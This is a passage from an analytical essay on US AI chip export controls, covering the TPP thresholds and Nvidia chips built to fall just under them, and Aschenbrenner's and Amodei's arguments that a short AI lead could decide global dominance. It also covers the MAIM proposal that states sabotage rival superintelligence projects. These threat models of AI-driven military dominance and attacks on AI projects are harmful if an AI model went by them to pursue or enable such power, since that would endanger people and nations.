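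A list of restricted companies works only to the extent that the government knows who is buying. Miller writes that a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC before 2024, and that the shell company was a larger source of chips for Huawei than China's own factories. Controls on the largest chipmaking machines are easier to enforce. ASML makes only dozens of its advanced lithography machines a year, each takes several aircraft to move, and the company keeps its own staff on site to run them. Miller put the chance of China getting one through a third country at close to zero.

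Japan and the Netherlands introduced similar controls soon after the American rule, though The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says Washington pressured them into it.

### Total processing performance

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip if it reached both of two thresholds, one for how fast it calculates and one, set at 600 gigabytes per second, for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Data exchange matters because thousands of chips have to work together to train a large model.

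In 2023 the department renamed its measure of calculating speed "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits used to represent each number in the calculation. AI chips can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying operations per second by bit length gives roughly the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

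Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. (Nvidia often advertises twice that speed, but the higher figure assumes that the chip can skip many of the calculations.) That TPP is more than three times the 2022 limit of 4,800. The older A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,992, just over the limit.

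Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800. These had the same total processing performance as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell them in China. Developers could still train large models on them, though somewhat less efficiently.

In October 2023 the department closed this gap. As CSET explains, it dropped the test of data exchange, the one that Nvidia had designed its Chinese products around. It replaced it with a test of performance density:

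Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

This second measure was supposed to stop buyers from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The new rule has two tiers. Chips for data centres fall in the upper tier if their TPP is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 and their density is at least 5.92. These need a licence. The lower tier, as Export Compliance Daily sets it out, covers chips that meet either of these conditions:

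- TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

Exporters could ship lower-tier chips without an ordinary licence if they notified the government first, which gave officials a chance to object. The rule was more lenient towards gaming chips, but it still covered the fastest ones.

Nvidia then designed the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, 32 points below the 2,400 in the lower tier's first line. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 in the second line. A 400-square-millimetre chip with the same performance would have had a density of 5.92 and needed a licence.

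| Chip | TPP | Density | Data exchange (GB/s) | Below the 2022 limits? | Below the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | No | No |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Yes | No |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | No | No |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | Yes | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 could exchange data with other chips as fast as the H100, because the 2023 rule no longer limited this speed. TPP also doesn't measure memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, and the H20's memory was faster than the original H100's. A buyer would need about seven H20s to match the TPP of one H100, but far fewer to run models at the same speed. McGuire calls the failure to restrict the H20 an oversight. The second Trump administration blocked it in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July.

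Miller reports that China legally imported around 1 million of these downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024, while Huawei was on course to make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If all the imports were H20s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 150,000 H100s. The rules made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, but for the first two and a half years they left a large legal supply.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

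By late 2024 officials worried that China would get its compute through other countries. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported that the Biden administration was preparing worldwide caps on AI chip sales, with a focus on Southeast Asia and the Gulf. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the administration issued the resulting rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule.

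The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could not buy them. The standard cap was 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies in the middle group could get more if they met security standards and cut supply chain ties with China. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that the caps were an admission that Washington could not police every sale. With fewer spare chips around the world, fewer could reach China. The rule also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models.

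One former official described the aim to Chivvis as "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers". That went well beyond "small yard, high fence", Sullivan's phrase for the policy, which meant strict protection for a small number of technologies. A former senior official told Chivvis that the phrase had always meant different things to different people, even inside the administration. Triolo, a consultancy partner who leads work on China and technology policy, argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the yard kept growing until it included large parts of the chip industry.

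Washington never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. McGuire says it is still technically on the books.

### The reasons officials gave

In 2022 the Commerce Department gave three main reasons for the controls, none of which depends on a lasting lead in AI. Advanced chips could help China design nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. They could improve its armed forces through autonomous systems and faster planning, logistics and battlefield decisions. They could also help the Chinese government track its own citizens.

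The weapons argument does not account for the chip limits, although it was the easiest to explain. Chhabra has said that the development of language models was a "big focus" in 2022, but that people found it easier to understand that the same chips go into computers that model nuclear weapons. He added that nuclear weapons modeling uses too few chips for export controls to affect it much.

The way the government measured chips supports him. Weapons designers' physical simulations mostly use 64-bit arithmetic, and the H100 peaks at about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. That gives a score of 67 × 64, or about 4,300, which is below the 4,800 limit. The H100 exceeded the limit only because of its speed at the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses. The separate controls on supercomputers do limit 64-bit speed, so weapons modelling was a real concern, but whoever wrote the chip limits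 had AI in mind.

The military argument is stronger. Critics point out that most weapons use old and simple chips, many of which China can make. Miller compares a modern weapon to a car, where simple chips work the windows but the most valuable features depend on advanced ones, some of them in distant data centres. The Cairo Review counters that China's leading AI developers are civilian companies with few or no military links. Chhabra thinks this makes little difference, because no Chinese technology company has been able to refuse the security services since the government moved against Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba. If he is right, the United States can't supply chips to Chinese companies without also supplying China's army. Most of the harm from the controls would still fall on ordinary commercial users, which he is willing to accept.

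Sullivan also argued in his speech that export controls could wear down an enemy's forces as well as keep technology from it. As evidence, he said the controls on Russia had forced it to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment.

### Whether officials expected a decisive lead

There is strong evidence that officials in 2022 believed more compute would produce better AI, but much weaker evidence that they expected the first country to reach human-level AI to dominate the rest.

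McGuire says the administration's theory in 2021 and 2022 was that the scaling laws would hold. Some of his colleagues were certain of it, while he thought it a strong possibility, but he says they all thought the controls were worth imposing either way. He explained why only for the case in which AI chips turn out to matter a lot, which is also when the Treasury's objections are least persuasive. The benefits he describes are better logistics, better battlefield decisions, an advantage in cyber operations and a stronger economy. These benefits are good reasons to want a large lead, but they fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

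Miller's account has changed somewhat. In the Noahpinion interview, from about 2023, he gave three reasons for the timing of the controls: fear of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, the progress of Chinese chipmakers, and the failure of threatened sanctions to deter Russia from invading Ukraine. He mentioned AI as something armed forces were starting to use. By 2025 he was writing that the October 2022 rule focused specifically on AI, because officials had been following the scaling laws. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) quotes him calling the NSC's conclusion that advanced chips would drive AI progress "the real cause" of the controls. The two explanations are compatible, and the limits on flash storage, which has little to do with training AI, suggest that the earlier one was partly right. Miller doesn't say in either account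 that officials expected the winner in AI to dominate the world.

The best evidence for that expectation comes from Chivvis, who writes that Biden officials saw the restrictions as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They thought the first country to have advanced AI, quantum computing or biotechnology would make outsized gains from it, and that losing would be disastrous. But Chivvis published this in 2026, after it had become normal in Washington to talk about a race to AGI. Former officials had a reason to describe their policy as farsighted, and may have remembered their early thinking as clearer than it was. In his September 2022 speech, Sullivan named AI as one of several important technologies and did not mention AGI.

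Transformer says that the belief in "irreversible dominance" partly drove the controls, but its own chronology shows that belief spreading mostly after the first rule. It writes that senior officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after that rule. The idea that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage then became popular in Washington, along with the expectation that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly. Brookings also links the 2023 update and the Diffusion Rule to hopes of reaching superintelligence first. It offers no documents or testimony for this, and its claim that AI progress had stalled has not held up. Programmable Mutter's *America's Plan to Control Global AI* also describes the Diffusion Rule as a bet on chips, scaling and the early arrival of AGI.

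This reading fits the Diffusion Rule better than it fits the earlier rules. A government that only wanted to keep chips from the Chinese army would have less reason to limit how many Portugal or India could buy. The risk of smuggling explains some of the caps, but a worldwide system to keep the largest AI clusters in trusted hands makes most sense if its designers expected those clusters to produce something extraordinarily powerful.

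### Who shaped the policy

Some critics trace the controls to a small network of researchers, donors and companies. The Cairo Review starts with AI safety researchers, including Bostrom, who were looking for ways to stop anyone from misusing advanced AI. It argues that this general concern turned into a plan to slow down China in 2021 and 2022. Several of the officials who carried out the plan came from CSET, whose major donors included Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. Transformer adds that Jason Matheny, CSET's first director and later a White House technology adviser, had studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Open Philanthropy also funded RAND and a programme that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

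Much of this is documented. Chivvis, who is not hostile to the policy, also says that many of Biden's technology advisers had formed their views at places such as CSET, and that the NSC informally consulted leading AI laboratories when it assessed the risks. The laboratories therefore had some influence before the first rule. Critics also have grounds to point out that Chhabra has since moved to Anthropic to run its national security policy. The company campaigns for tighter controls and would gain if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

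The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which if anything makes its criticism of the foundation more credible. The Cairo Review essay was written by someone who has worked with Graylin, whose arguments against the race appeared earlier, and who shares many of his views. Nvidia had far more money at stake than any think tank, and an NSC official speaking to Chivvis described the company's lobbying against the controls as a "scorched-earth campaign".

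The network helps explain why the policy came to focus on the computing power behind large AI models, a month before ChatGPT made those models famous. Few people outside the AI laboratories took the scaling laws seriously in 2022, but several of those who did were working in the White House. The network cannot explain why the United States wanted to restrict Chinese technology at all. The Trump administration had already acted against Huawei and SMIC, and the NSC needed the support of the Pentagon and other departments to overcome the Treasury's opposition.

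## October 2024 to 2025: The lab leaders' case that a short lead can decide

The Biden administration mostly defended its chip rules without claiming that the leader in AI would dominate the world. Two people from the AI industry came much closer to that claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic followed in October. Both thought that a lead of about two years could decide who sets the terms for everyone else, but they disagreed about how AI would produce that result and how much chips mattered.

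### Aschenbrenner: from automated research to military power

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with AI research. In Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he points out that AI researchers do all their work on computers, so AI could take over their jobs before anyone solves robotics. He expected companies to have tens of millions of processors by 2027, enough to run the equivalent of 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory when he wrote.

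Better algorithms were already cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, or 100,000 over a decade. Aschenbrenner thought automated researchers could do that decade of work in a year. He assumed that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress only ten times faster, because the researchers would have to share a limited supply of computers for their experiments.

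His friend James Bradbury suspected that even this was too optimistic. Tens of thousands of academics study machine learning, yet they contribute little to the best models, and Bradbury thought this was because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that most of them work on the wrong problems and don't know what the big laboratories know. He also expected automated researchers to waste less compute. Colleagues agreed with him that avoiding bugs and running only the most useful experiments would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

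Progress might still stall as the easy ideas run out. Aschenbrenner responds with a rough calculation. Over four years, algorithms became about 100 times as efficient, while the research effort at a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. If ten times the effort produces a hundredfold improvement, and that improvement lets a laboratory run a hundred times as many automated researchers, the process sustains itself. But this calculation attributes the efficiency gain to research effort alone. If training compute doubled every six months, it grew about 250-fold in the same four years, and bigger computers probably contributed to the gain. An explosion of progress within one year would happen without most of that growth in hardware.

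Aschenbrenner allows for delays with a slower scenario in which AI speeds up research 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, more than threefold a year later, and tenfold in 2028 or 2029.

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do in a war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. An American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which would make a lead of one to three years as decisive as the coalition's. Kokotajlo had similarly calculated in 2019 that if progress ran at ten times the usual speed, a two-year lead would equal 20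 years of ordinary progress.

The same arithmetic doesn't support his further claim that "mere months" might be enough. At ten times the usual speed, a six-month lead is worth only five years of progress. For it to be worth 20 years, progress would have to be 40 times the usual speed. He supports this claim with a different argument, that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it. Even before the leading country had built a new arsenal, the first such systems might disable older armed forces by hacking, or threaten every enemy leader with small drones.

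Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would be decisive even against a country that has them. He argues that better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage its missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. He mentions an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99%. At that rate, if all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, three would have got through. He doesn't estimate how long the drones and interceptors would take to build, and Bostrom expected progress to be slowest where it depends on building things.

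Aschenbrenner praised chip controls but did not think they would be enough to keep China behind. He expected Chinese factories to make adequate chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, at a higher cost that Beijing could afford. The largest computing clusters would need about 100 gigawatts of electricity, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. He saw algorithms as the main American advantage, one that might soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he thought China could easily steal them, and that laboratories would leak the most important ones within 12 to 24 months unless they quickly improved security.

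He wanted a lead partly for safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months to make sure it could control its AI, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. He expected an early treaty to fail, because a few months of secret work could give a country that cheated an overwhelming advantage. He thought the United States should offer China a deal once it was clearly going to win. China would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for accepting limits on dangerous technology.

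### Amodei: the entente strategy

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), recommended a similar policy but predicted less sudden change. Most of the essay is about how AI could improve medicine and reduce poverty. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought this could arrive as early as 2026.

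Amodei sees no strong reason to expect such AI to favour democracy, and he worries that it will make propaganda and surveillance more effective. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when it arrives. His "entente strategy", which he credits to a forthcoming RAND paper, has four steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain, develops AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
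2. It uses AI to achieve clear military superiority.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support, much as the American Atoms for Peace programme shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s.
4. Its adversaries become so isolated that they do better by taking the same offer and giving up the competition.

Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the position they had at the end of the Cold War.

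In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, he explained how the strategy fits with his worries about AI safety. He argued that a law can slow down all American companies at once, but nothing comparable binds both the United States and China. If the two countries are level, neither can risk being careful. If the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months of that lead making its systems safe. Export controls appealed to him because they widen the lead without making American companies go faster. He said the plan was to negotiate international rules from a strong position, not to crush China, which he doubted would work. China could still rent American models for drug research, for example, while the provider blocked questions about weapons.

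Amodei explains the military step least. Elsewhere in the essay he lists things that greater intelligence cannot speed up much, such as experiments, building hardware, and the behaviour of governments. He applies the list carefully to curing diseases but not to winning an arms race, although new weapons also need testing and factories. In a footnote he writes that AI will probably help build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine.

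Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, replied in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy would damage American security whatever one thinks of China. His main objection is that nobody knows how to control the AI that the winner would own.

### The dispute over DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million to train V3 to about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which added training in step-by-step reasoning, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

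Critics of the controls thought this showed that the policy had failed or even backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that because chips were scarce, Chinese engineers were learning to use them more efficiently, so the controls might be speeding up China's progress while costing American companies sales.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and that its low cost was normal. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year, and judged V3 to be about a factor of two worse than competing American models. A model that comes a year later and is a factor of two worse should cost about an eighth as much (4 × 2 = 8). Eight times DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his statement that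 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's comparable model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. DeepSeek's figure left out research, failed attempts and the cost of owning the chips.

This calculation depends heavily on the fourfold guess. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that rate V3 should have cost a little under a third as much as Sonnet, and DeepSeek looks somewhat ahead of the trend. But Amodei's explanation of why costs fall is persuasive. American companies also want to save compute, because they can use it to train a smarter model. Scarcity therefore isn't needed to explain DeepSeek's efficiency, and American laboratories could apply its published methods to far more chips.

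Amodei also argued that DeepSeek had plenty of chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had reported that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips from the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. Some were H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, and some were H20s, which were still legal. About 10,000 were reportedly H100s, which Amodei thought must have come through smugglers or a shell company. DeepSeek had not confirmed these numbers, and Nvidia said DeepSeek's work fully complied with export controls.

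If the numbers are right, DeepSeek's success is little guide to what a Chinese laboratory could do under strict controls. But they are also embarrassing for supporters of the controls, because they would mean that China's best laboratory was still reasonably well supplied after more than two years of restrictions. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek had between a third and a half as many chips as the major American AI companies, and wrote that it was not much more short of resources than they were. He took its mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since otherwise it would have bought only H100s. The mixture is evidence that the rules were a nuisance to DeepSeek, but not that they held it back much.

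DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already said in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, that his company's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. At the time, his hedge fund, High-Flyer, provided all of DeepSeek's funding. Liang was in a good position to know, and his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls helped him.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that DeepSeek had closed a record first round of outside funding and then sought at least 10 billion yuan more. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, which The Low Down published as *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang calls the shortage of AI talent a passing phase that two or three years of training would fix. DeepSeek did not immediately comment on the transcript. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* describes DeepSeek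 as accepting the limits of its current hardware and planning for a much more distant future. Liang does not seem to believe that being a year late means losing.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison pointed out that Amodei's essay never mentions that DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so anyone can run its models. Amodei told ChinaTalk that this was mostly a "red herring", because customers care about how good a model is. That may be true commercially, but publishing the weights matters for the entente strategy. If a Chinese company gives away models that are only months behind American ones, other countries have less reason to support the American coalition in exchange for access to AI.

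### One leading power or two

Amodei was more concerned about the next few years than about V3. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and expected building it to take millions of chips and cost tens of billions of dollars. He thought several American companies would have that many chips, and that what happened next would depend on whether China had them too.

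If China could get the chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both the United States and China. Amodei did not expect this balance to last. Even with equally good AI, China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses, and its large industrial base could help it take a commanding lead. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", and only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a time. Because AI can help make better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

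Amodei thought access to chips would determine which of these two worlds came about, because smuggling has limits. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, enough for DeepSeek's 50,000 chips, but they would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. He also told ChinaTalk that Chinese chip factories would probably need 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the critical period would be over by 2030 at the latest.

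Amodei's own estimate of falling training costs implies that a shortage of chips would delay China but not shut it out. If training gets four times cheaper each year, a model that takes a million chips when it first appears will take 250,000 a year later and 62,500 after two years. A laboratory with 50,000 chips could train it after about two years and two months, as long as it had learned the methods. That is close to the two years Amodei considers the longest possible lead. A unipolar world would therefore last only if the leader did something decisive during the delay.

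China had also already obtained many chips. RAND researcher Lennart Heim estimates in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that Huawei's shell company got about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside chips, from TSMC. Together they could supply as much computing power as about 1 million H100s. Amodei had written that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. He may be right, but Huawei got these dies by ordering them under another company's name.

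404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* disputes that an American "AI dystopia" and a Chinese one are the only possibilities, though its writer would prefer the American one.

### Heim: equal models, unequal compute

Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, but thought this would matter less than people feared. He compared compute to a factory's production lines. A company with few lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many units or try many new designs. China could likewise concentrate its compute on one excellent model, but it would have less left for running that model, supporting several competing laboratories and testing new ideas.

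He put American compute at roughly ten times China's, although the shares he gave, 77% and 12%, imply a ratio of just over six. If the tenfold figure were right, the United States could put ten times as many AI workers into its economy, including AI research.

Heim was harsh about enforcement. News of planned limits on high-speed memory chips leaked in July 2024, five months before they took effect, and Chinese companies bought enough for the next few years. Chinese chipmakers on the Entity List built physical bridges to neighbouring plants that were not on it, to use the equipment there. Heim still thought the controls had slowed China substantially, and that they might slow it more as training runs grew. Matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would take about 300,000 of Huawei's best chips, more electricity and harder engineering.

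Heim's forecast of equal models was somewhat early, since Chinese models stayed some months behind. But his argument only requires the models to be close, and it has held up better than Amodei's. Espionage also undermines it less, because a thief who steals a model still needs chips to run it. However, Heim's argument supports a weaker conclusion, because ten times as many AI workers would make the United States richer and its armed forces stronger but would fall far short of enabling it to disarm China.

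Heim's argument supports a decisive advantage only if the extra AI workers improve AI much faster than China's can. If Bradbury is right that research depends mainly on compute for experiments, automated researchers will make slower progress everywhere, but the country with more chips will still progress faster than its rivals, which would favor the United States. If clever researchers can do without much compute, progress could be explosive, but chip controls would do less to hold China back.

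### Which premises carry the conclusion

A short lead decides the contest only if AI greatly speeds up its own development, the leader turns better AI into usable power before its rival catches up, and the rival can't steal the results.

Aschenbrenner defends the premise about self-improvement in detail, with numbers that readers can check, while Amodei says only that it is possible. So far events have favoured Aschenbrenner. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its AI. That fits Aschenbrenner's forecast of a nearly automated engineer in 2026 or 2027. The figure doesn't measure how much faster the research was going, and he expected the tenfold acceleration only later. Amodei's date for AI that surpasses almost everyone at almost everything has not passed either.

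The premise about weapons has much less support. The Gulf War shows what a 20-year technological lead can do, but not that AI could produce such a lead in time. The methods for defeating nuclear forces are only possible inventions. Aschenbrenner also expected countries to have strong incentives to attack an enemy's AI data centres before the enemy's advantage became permanent, which would leave the leader even less time. Nothing since 2024 has tested whether a lead in AI can overcome nuclear deterrence.

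Aschenbrenner and Amodei both admitted that the secrecy they needed did not exist. Aschenbrenner was more blunt, while Amodei told ChinaTalk that keeping the best models from foreign governments for two years would be "quite challenging". Amodei hoped that American counterintelligence and the models themselves would help. He added that a thief could easily run a stolen model but would find it much harder to use it to build the next one. This difficulty and a shortage of chips to run the model on are his best answer to theft, but they make theft less useful without preventing it.

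The lead was also shorter than the two years Amodei wanted, which included six months for safety. He estimated that V3 was only 7 to 10 months behind, so a six-month pause would have used up most of the lead. In 2026 he still called for the industry to slow down.

### What the authors stood to gain

Aschenbrenner used the essay as the investment case for a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, reports that the fund managed $1.5 billion by October 2025. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that it grew to $45 billion before a fall in AI-related shares nearly destroyed it in July 2026. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* puts its size before the crisis lower, at more than $20 billion, and estimates that it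 still has a $5 billion stake in Anthropic. The couple in Roytburg's title are Aschenbrenner and Amodei's chief of staff. The fund gains when companies and governments spend heavily on AI, even if no country gains a decisive advantage, and they are more likely to spend heavily if they believe his forecasts.

The Decoder notes that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that the company has a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. This matters most for Amodei's claims that outsiders could not check, such as what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train and the internal tests in which he says it stayed well ahead of V3. Outsiders could check his general argument about falling costs without trusting Anthropic. Heim's employer, RAND, sells neither chips nor AI models, though it has taken money from Open Philanthropy.

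In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts were better on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to respond to rapid progress by taking over the leading laboratories and tightening security around them. Instead, it made commercial deals and loosened the export controls.

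## 2025 to 2026: Whether rivals would allow a monopoly, and whether its owner could control it

Aschenbrenner and Amodei wrote mostly about how the United States could get ahead in AI, and less about how it would stay ahead. A lead turns into lasting dominance only if rivals leave the leading project alone until it succeeds, their nuclear weapons then stop protecting them, and the winner can control what it has built. Critics challenged all three assumptions in 2025 and 2026. Some also doubted that China was trying to reach superintelligence first.

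### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, and carry out the threat if necessary, rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Because several countries can make this threat, they concluded, none can safely bid for a monopoly. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

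The analogy is loose, because a nuclear power threatens to hit back after an attack, whereas a saboteur has to act before the rival's superintelligence exists. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the better comparison is with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. American readers may find the logic easier to accept with the roles reversed. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument, raises the question of what Washington would do if Beijing were ahead and close to AI that improves itself.

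MAIM is both a prediction that countries will threaten each other's projects, whether or not anyone plans it, and a recommendation for making this less chaotic. Governments would tell each other which activities they would not tolerate, escalate in steps, and work towards inspections. This works only if a country can see its rival's project, attack it, and make the rival believe the threat.

A dangerous project is hard to spot because there is no obvious point at which the danger begins. Hendrycks proposes a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs does all the research that produces the next AI. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this would be very late to react, because the research might by then move too fast for anyone to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that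 most projections leave months or years to react.

Abecassis also points out that developers hand over research to AI gradually, so a country can approach the line without clearly crossing it. AI already does most of the programming for Anthropic's products, and there is no public sign that any foreign government considers this a provocation. Inspections would help, but *Superintelligence Strategy* expects countries to obtain them by threatening sabotage, and countries can't make a precise threat without already knowing what the rival is doing.

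Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice if the grid went down, while a country watching an AI project has to judge how close the project is to something nobody has built, when even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do.

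Reaching the project looks easier, because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide, most laboratories have poor security, and the chip supply chain has many weak points. Abecassis accepts much of this but thinks sabotage, like the Stuxnet attack on Iran, would only cause delays. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, and both carry on more slowly. He concludes that a delay would not deter a government that expects to rule the world if it succeeds. A stronger deterrent would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which is much more dangerous.

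A delay could still matter a great deal if the lead is as short as the one over DeepSeek's V3, but only if the saboteur keeps developing its own AI at full speed. If both sides lose six months, as tends to happen in the war games, the gap stays the same.

Making the threat believable may be the hardest part, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of Rendall's co-authors, argues that this kind of deterrence works only if the important decision-makers believe in it, and that some of them will always be unaware of it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND add that a country has little reason to give in, since it would lose about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could at least push a determined rival towards safer methods and force it to spend money on protection.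 They also doubt that any country would continue despite the threat. The first part of their answer is plausible, but those effects would slow a monopoly rather than prevent one.

MAIM also conflicts with the laboratory security that hawks want. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that under MAIM, laboratories would need enough security to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, but not so much that rival governments could no longer watch and interfere. Aschenbrenner wanted the laboratories secured against China. If the United States followed his advice, China might reasonably conclude that the Americans were preparing to break out.

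Oscar Delaney, who had criticised MAIM in Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, a joint essay, later tried to put numbers on it. In Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, he gives three estimates:

- a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence
- a 60% chance that, if so, China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage
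- a 60% chance that the United States will then back down

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that the whole process slows AI by six months or more. But by his definitions, a six-month delay needs only the first two steps, so its probability should be 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. The inputs are guesses, but if they are right, an American bid for superintelligence would more likely than not escape serious sabotage.

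Hawks can therefore reply that the danger is real but manageable. Delaney writes that a government that preferred to race could protect its data centres, promise severe retaliation, and persuade China that it does not intend to crush it. Persuading China would be difficult. Aschenbrenner proposed promising non-interference, but a country with a decisive advantage could break that promise without fear of the consequences. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though he doubts it would want to limit itself in this way.

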